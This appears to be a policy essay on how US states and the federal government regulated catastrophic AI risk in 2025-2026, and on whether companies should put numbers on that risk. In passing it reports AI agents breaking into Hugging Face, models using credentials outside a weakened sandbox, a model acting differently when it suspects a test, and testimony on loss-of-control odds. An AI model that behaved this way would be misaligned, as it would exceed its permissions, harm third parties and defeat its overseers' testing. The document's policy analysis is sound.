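The lack of a number matters less in SB 53 than it did in SB 1047. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have barred a company from selling a product that posed an "unreasonable risk." SB 53 uses the definition mainly to specify what companies must write about, so a company that is unsure whether a risk is material can discuss it anyway.

### What lawmakers estimated

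California requires state agencies to publish a standardised analysis of the costs, benefits and alternatives when they write a regulation with an economic impact of more than $50 million in a year. The requirement doesn't apply to bills.

Appropriations committees examine how bills affect public budgets. For SB 53, the relevant items were staff to receive incident reports, enforcement by the attorney general, and planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. This kind of fiscal analysis does not cover what companies will spend, how much the law will delay useful products, how likely a catastrophe is, or how much the law will reduce that likelihood. Those questions fall outside the committees' ordinary job, and no other official body seems to have covered them.

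A rough calculation would have been possible. Suppose the companies together spend $20 million a year on complying, which is an invented figure. At $13 million per life, an incident that kills 50 people costs $650 million, so the law would break even if it prevented one such incident about every 32 years. For an incident that killed 10,000 people, the law would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of the incident by 1 in 6,500. Both break-even points look modest for a law that costs this little, and legislators could have debated them in public.

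Supporters could reply that compliance costs are low because companies already did most of what the law requires. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports that many AI companies published safety reports voluntarily, though not consistently. But if companies would have published the same reports anyway, the law adds little safety. Its benefit comes from requiring reports from companies that would otherwise have published less or stopped.

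### What developers have to publish

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The revenue threshold protects small firms but is unrelated to how dangerous a model is.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, which capability thresholds it uses, what safeguards it applies, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. It must review the framework every year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

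In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, but not the public, regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. In this respect California went further than the EU, whose AI Act exempts research and testing before release.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They were taking a test at the time, but it was designed to measure hacking skill, not deception. A lawyer could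 argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to California.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework.

### New York's version

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In a statement on the New York State Senate website, they justified it by citing warnings from "the people who know AI best" about cyberattacks, bioweapons and severe financial crimes. They also cited Sam Altman in support. Like the open letters, they relied on expert opinion, and their statement gives no estimate of the risk or of what the bill would achieve.

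The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Wording on probability | "Unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" | "Unreasonable risk" |
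| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

Hayden Field reported in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* that more than 150 parents urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill unchanged, calling it "minimalist guardrails". Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it largely on California's model. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, 45 months after the pause letter.

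No published calculation explains why California chose 50 casualties and New York 100, or why SB 1047 set its damage threshold at half of SB 53's. The exact numbers probably matter little in practice, because a model that could help someone kill 50 people with a pathogen could very likely help them kill 100, and a company would use the same tests for both.

### Objections from two directions

The retreat from SB 1047 to SB 53 won over some opponents. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had criticised SB 1047, told TechCrunch that SB 53 was a "victory for reasonable voices". Companies that still objected mostly complained about having to satisfy several governments at once. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to similar federal or European ones. Duplicate paperwork is a real burden, though a smaller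 one because the California and New York laws are similar. Federal attempts to override state AI laws would, if successful, remove both the duplication and the state laws' requirements.

People who find the laws too weak disagree about what is missing. *Testimony* (2026), written for a New York Senate hearing in January, accepts the need to regulate disasters with 100 deaths but objects that concentrating on them leaves out harms AI is already causing. It calls for controls on systems of every size. Others want stricter rules for the same disasters. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, in a public reply to a critic reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

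That critic was Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53. Besides its main safety policy, Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin says is weaker and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Amodei defends the separate document as necessary for flexibility. Whatever Anthropic's motives, SB 53 gives every developer a reason to do the same, because the state can fine a company for breaking a promise in its official framework but not for leaving the promise out.

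### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is typical of what companies publish. It concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is much higher than California's threshold of 50 casualties. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

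OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk category, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it opens up entirely new routes to severe harm. OpenAI tests each model, and staff decide from the results whether it has crossed a threshold. A "High" model needs safeguards before release, such as filters on dangerous questions, and a "Critical" one needs them during development as well. The company then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

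A probability would belong in that last step, but "sufficiently" has no numerical definition. In November 2026 OpenAI added safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage of use. They may make the company's reasoning easier to check, but they still need a definition of "safe enough".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a similar system of thresholds and a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. Calvin says the third version, from 2026, abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei again cites the need for flexibility. SB 53 allows a company to drop a promise from its official framework but requires it to publish the change and its reasons.

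### What "low" rests on

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the danger from its current models as a whole. A 2025 pilot report put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic was moderately confident, based on tests and training records, that the model had no consistent harmful goals. Even if it had such goals, it did not seem able to carry out a complicated plan without staff noticing. Anthropic also examined specific ways the model could cause a disaster, such as slipping flaws into safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and explained why each was unlikely.

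In November 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low", Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In one set of tests, Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the model used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but the tests don't measure the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on what agents do in ordinary use and whether people stop them.

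Testing alone cannot justify a very low estimate of a model's failure rate. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a serious failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. A thousand such tests therefore show that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would take 3 million tests. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

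Outside reviewers can judge whether the argument is coherent. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology of one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2026 but agreed that the risk was low. METR had no product to sell, which makes its agreement more credible. But METR and Anthropic may mean different things by "low". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this problem by publishing a scale, on which "very unlikely" means a probability of 10% or less and "exceptionally unlikely" means 1% or less. An AI company could publish a similar scale without claiming more precision than it has.

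Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a numerical probability of catastrophe in a framework or risk report. SB 53 may discourage companies from publishing one, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and "0.1%" is easier to prove wrong than "low". The law does excuse statements made in good faith.

Individuals at these companies speak more openly. Amodei told an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His colleague Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within ten years at over 10%. These figures concern later models, so they do not contradict a rating of "low" for present ones. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger made this distinction himself, saying that he considered current risks low and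 was describing a future without proper safeguards. Still, a reader who looks only at the official documents would not learn that the people in charge expect the danger to grow so much.

### Ten hours at City Hall

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council met to examine AI risk, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. All 51 members sat as one committee for the first time since 2022. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026).

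*It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports what three former employees of leading AI companies said at the city hearing about losing control of AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, came voluntarily, and the council had subpoenaed the other two.

| Witness | Former employer | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI and Anthropic | "More likely than not" that humanity loses control on the current path |
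| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | "Roughly one in three" for an AI takeover |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | No number reported from his testimony |

When he resigned, Coxon had put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%. The two statements are compatible if he thinks people would usually survive a loss of control, or that it may come later than the next decade. If both covered the same ten years, they would imply at most a one in five chance that a loss of control ends in extinction. He said only that it "could", and newspapers that put "human extinction" in their headlines made it hard for readers to notice the difference between loss of control and extinction.

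Kokotajlo's evidence was easier for a council to use. He said the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had received reasonable-looking scores on their alignment tests. He compared the field more to psychology than to engineering, because developers train these systems without designing their inner workings. If he is right about the scores, a company can rate agents as acceptable shortly before they attack someone, which is a good reason to be careful with any rating of "low".

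The New York City Council had announced in September that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would testify under oath. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists their representatives. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, while the other three sent policy staff.

The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied, "I don't know", and added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer argued that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will keep control of them. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).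 Dwyer then repeated that a commitment to safety mattered, not the percentage.

Shane Cahill of Meta said he did not have in front of him the precise framework for quantifying the risk, according to BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*. Menin found it "troubling at best" that he could not say what the risk was. Graham told the council that getting AI wrong would have real consequences and that companies must work hard on the science of reducing the risks. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of the four companies could put a number on the worst case. SpaceX's AI division stayed away despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to take it to court.

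The council was considering ten bills, including proposals to make companies disclose more about their AI tools, require third-party checks on AI systems in the city, let people sue, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines. Some, such as those on deceptive deepfakes and the effects of algorithms on jobs, had little to do with catastrophe. Before the hearing, Menin told Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, that the council was not looking to stifle innovation. The council does not appear to have voted on any of the bills by early December 2026. A city also has limited power over companies whose models run in data centres elsewhere, although it can decide what its own agencies buy.

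### Candour or unfinished work

The companies' answers are easier to defend than Menin acknowledged. She specified no event or date and asked about AI in general, so a complete answer would have had to cover rival companies, foreign governments and systems nobody has built. Forecasters have not agreed on that number even after months of organised debate. A policy director who made one up under oath would have misled the council, and lawyers would have used it in a later lawsuit.

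Dwyer's claim that the percentage doesn't matter is weaker. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, OpenAI should not train a model unless it believes the chance is below 1%. That is a numerical limit, and a company must estimate the risk to know whether it has met it. An "extremely strong case" also has to include evidence that catastrophe is very unlikely.

The argument on Menin's side is that other hazardous industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, estimate their risks. Their engineers have better data than AI developers, but governments also estimate risks with much poorer data. Britain's National Risk Register sorts dangers, including deliberate attacks, into five bands of probability, from less than 0.2% to more than 25%. Officials place an attack in a band by judging who might want to carry it out, whether they could, and how well defended the target is. These estimates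 may be wrong by a factor of five, but ministers can still use them to compare the risk of an attack with that of a flood.

The companies could do something similar for the narrower harms that state law already requires them to assess. Menin might have learned more by asking each company how likely its own models were to contribute to more than 50 deaths in the coming year, and what evidence supported the answer. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, developers have test results, records of attempted misuse and published methods for turning these into a range, though it may be very wide. They also know how often their agents have exceeded their permissions and over how many hours of work, which outsiders cannot find out. Meta could publish the framework for quantifying the risk that Cahill's reply suggested it has. If no such framework exists, the council was right to be troubled.

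"I don't know" is probably the most accurate answer a company can give about extinction or a permanent loss of control. It is also an odd answer from a business that is building the technology as fast as it can, and it supports Dwyer's other statement, that developers should not train systems they cannot show to be controllable. Neither California's law nor New York's prohibits such training. SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, came closest with its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

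## US federal action in 2026

At the start of 2026, no federal rule required frontier developers to take any specific action on catastrophic risk. By the end of June, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release. Officials do not appear to have published an estimate of the danger, how much their actions reduced it, or what those actions cost.

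### Rules that came and went

President Joe Biden imposed the first federal duties on frontier developers in October 2023, seven months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. His executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about it, explain how they protected it and share their safety test results, but they did not need permission to release it.

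Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. His administration also scrapped a Biden rule that placed export controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Lawfare. In December 2025 Trump asked for a federal law to override state AI laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). California's SB 53 was then about to take effect.

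### An order about hacking

Anthropic changed the debate in April 2026 by announcing that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. Some officials began to talk publicly about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. A draft executive order in May offered the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer shared it with other partners. The final version cut this to 30 days, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports. Trump had postponed the signing because he feared that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

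On 2 June 2026, the president signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government early access to these models and to work with officials to choose the first outside users. Under a separate clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

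PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* treats the order as a return to Biden's policy. The resemblance is limited because Biden required information from every developer above a threshold, while participation under Trump's order is voluntary.

The order cites the Constitution and "the laws of the United States" as its authority but names no law that covers AI models. Heath (2026) objects in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad presidential discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The order contains no estimate of costs, benefits, or the probability or severity of an attack. It defines dangerous models by hacking ability alone, so it would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking. It does not mention loss of control.

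Some critics of the order wanted more oversight. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the order provides the right framework but should have made the reviews compulsory.

### Anthropic withdraws two models

Ten days later, on the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes Anthropic as saying that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The ban did not apply to Americans, but the company had no quick way to check users' nationality.

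The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular item needs an export licence. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls their extension to AI models unprecedented.

It is doubtful whether letting someone type questions into a model counts as an export. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that under the export rules, "theoretical or potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own systems on the answers, a practice Anthropic itself has warned about.

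The reason for the order is also disputed. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the stated danger came from reports that users could override Fable's guardrails, and that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* records two other theories. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. The other is that the order continued a feud over the limits Anthropic wanted on the Pentagon's use of its models.

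Published evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. If the guardrails were the problem, officials could have stated how often people bypassed them and what this let people do that they couldn't do with older models. But according to Recorded Future's *The Shift*, the government imposed the controls outside the existing frameworks for assessing AI risk. The order may still have been right, since Fable might have been dangerous that weekend, and waiting for a full risk model would then have meant acting too late. That would justify acting without the analysis on 12 June, but not leaving it unpublished six months later.

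Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the ban about two weeks later, allowing a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, stated that "appropriate safeguards are in place", which does not indicate how far the risk had fallen. The department removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts AI safety and governance worldwide.

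### From request to licence

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under restrictions, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general release, but officials asked it to begin with a limited one, and it agreed without being ordered to. The company said it did not believe that this kind of access process "should become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. By 8 July, the administration had cleared a broad launch.

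Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events together amount to licensing, though no single step does. His reason is that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. After one company lost two products on a Friday evening, its rivals will not treat the government's next request as optional.

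Conner's description fits June and July well. It is harder to tell whether it still fits, because companies have since released several more frontier models and the public does not know which ones officials reviewed or whether they objected to any. The system also lacks much of what licensing regimes normally give companies, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wants Congress to create that power openly, with disclosure and court review.

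### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Elon Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. In the preceding weeks, AI researchers and company leaders had warned that development was moving too fast. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that they work, and a board committee to read the results. Some companies already did these things or had promised to.

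The controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems, a danger the summer's incidents exposed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law requires the controls, and the White House announced no means of enforcing them.

| Date | Step | Legal basis | Stated danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on early access | General presidential authority | Cyberattacks and other threats to national security |
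| 12 June | Ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models | Export controls | Reports that users could override guardrails |
| 26 June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None; OpenAI agreed to a request | No official statement of the danger |
| 29 September | Accord with companies | None; voluntary | Models that hack or escape oversight |

An audit of whether controls work as designed does not measure how much risk remains, and the reported terms set no limit on that risk.

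In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono (2026) sees the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press he was sceptical of placing "so much faith in self-policing". A New York Times report the same day gave his doubts some support. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the report found that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack and that the company ignored them.

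### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary review. The White House says it finished on that date, but the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) wrote at the end of August that the government had missed the deadline. Outsiders cannot easily check which account is right, because the White House does not plan to publish the framework.

A few details of the framework have leaked. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, and that the framework states that it does not restrict open models after their release. Only participating companies can read the rest, according to The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers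 and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, used freedom of information law to request the framework, the names of the companies and the legal authority. It sued four government offices on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information.

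Secrecy makes the assessment hard for outsiders to judge. Suppose the NSA sets a model 100 hacking tasks and classes it as covered if it solves 60. An outsider would want to know why the threshold is 60, whether the tasks resemble real attacks, and how the NSA checks that a model is not hiding its abilities. The announced result would be the same whether officials chose 60 after months of modelling what criminals could do with such a system or with little analysis. Officials also help choose which organisations get a powerful model first, and secrecy makes any favouritism hard to detect.

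There are good security reasons to keep part of the process secret. Realistic hacking tests may depend on flaws in software that hospitals and armies still use, so publishing the tests would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores unreliable. Early access is valuable if defenders can fix weaknesses before criminals get the same model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that the order will help the government learn more about new AI abilities and protect critical infrastructure.

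These reasons for secrecy apply much more strongly to the test questions than to the legal basis, the list of companies or the number of models reviewed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The NRC similarly publishes its target for reactor core damage but not individual plants' security plans. Congressional committees that already handle secret intelligence could examine the tests, though the public would have to trust their verdict.

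### The lead over China

Hours before he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He described AI as a race with China that one country will win and the other will lose. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vice President JD Vance also preferred working with companies to regulating them. The US and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate further while America was ahead.

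Neither the June order nor the reported terms of the accord include an estimate of the cost of slowing down, though officials could have made a rough one. If keeping AI a year behind costs about $300 billion annually, as in the earlier break-even example, delaying every new model by 30 days costs about $25 billion a year, and the 90 days in the May draft would have cost about $75 billion. At $13 million per life, the 30-day delay breaks even if it prevents about 1,900 deaths a year, or if it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by about 1 in 520. The real cost is probably lower, because officials can test a model while its developer is still doing its own checks.

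The harm from losing ground to China is harder to estimate. It depends on how long the American lead is, how much of it a delay would use up, and what the country would lose by falling behind. Research can continue during a review before release, so a 30-day wait should shorten the lead by less than 30 days. Trump's remark that America is "leading by a lot" weakens his argument, because a short delay would use up little of a large lead.

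If coming second to China in AI meant defeat, even a small chance of it could outweigh the benefits of a safety rule. But that argument relies on multiplying an uncertain probability by an enormous loss, as does the argument for preventing extinction. A government that wants people who fear AI to quantify the risk should also quantify the risk of losing to China.

The clearest harm so far came from the administration's own ban. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that the ban signaled to foreign customers that they should not build their future on American AI. Lawfare argues that three years of chip restrictions did not give the US a lasting lead over China, and reports that Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. Their share of traffic was below 2% in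 late 2024. These figures show that customers have alternatives to American models, but they are weak evidence about who leads, because developers often use OpenRouter to find cheap models and many large businesses buy directly from American companies.

Chinese developers also limit what an American rule can achieve. If an open Chinese model soon matched a restricted American one, the restriction would delay the danger by only a few months, but that could be enough time to fix the most important software.

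### What companies and the public want

Some companies have asked for more regulation than the president wants. In 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would copy the requirements of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois, and would override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan would also strengthen the government's centre for testing frontier models and have it measure how far AI is improving itself. The law could stop states from adopting stricter rules later, which would suit OpenAI because it has lobbied against compulsory audits.

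At the White House, Amodei said that AI has "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had asked the federal government to help build the means to slow development. The accord contains no such means, though it says it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

Polls suggest that the public would accept slower AI progress. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. In a poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it.

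Both polls predate the events of 2026. Their questions about slowing down also did not include any drawbacks, and people who accept a delay in the abstract might object if it postponed a treatment they needed or if China took the lead. The answers show how Americans weigh safety against speed in general, but not whether the benefits of a 30-day review, or any other particular rule, outweigh its drawbacks.

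### Bills before Congress

Several federal bills would replace parts of this improvised system. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require developers to disclose more, accept independent audits and put frontier models through security tests. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Conner describes two others, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with dangerous models and the president's power over them.

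The conflict with the states is unresolved. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan group circulated a draft bill in June that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. How much this would weaken protection depends on what the federal rules require. If they matched SB 53, the change would do little more than spare developers duplicate paperwork. But if Congress suspended the state laws first and then failed to agree on a framework, California's requirements could lapse without a federal replacement.

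Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Trump still opposed federal legislation in late September, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that technical progress had made the recommendations of an earlier congressional task force obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

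Published summaries of the bills mention audits, tests and reports, but no duty to estimate how likely a catastrophe is or how much the bill would reduce that likelihood. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates what a bill would cost the government and whether it would impose large costs on companies, but it does not put a value on the disasters a law might prevent. Congress could instead require whichever agency reviews the models to publish a yearly range for narrower harms, such as the expected damage from AI-assisted ransomware, and to explain how its reviews had changed that range.
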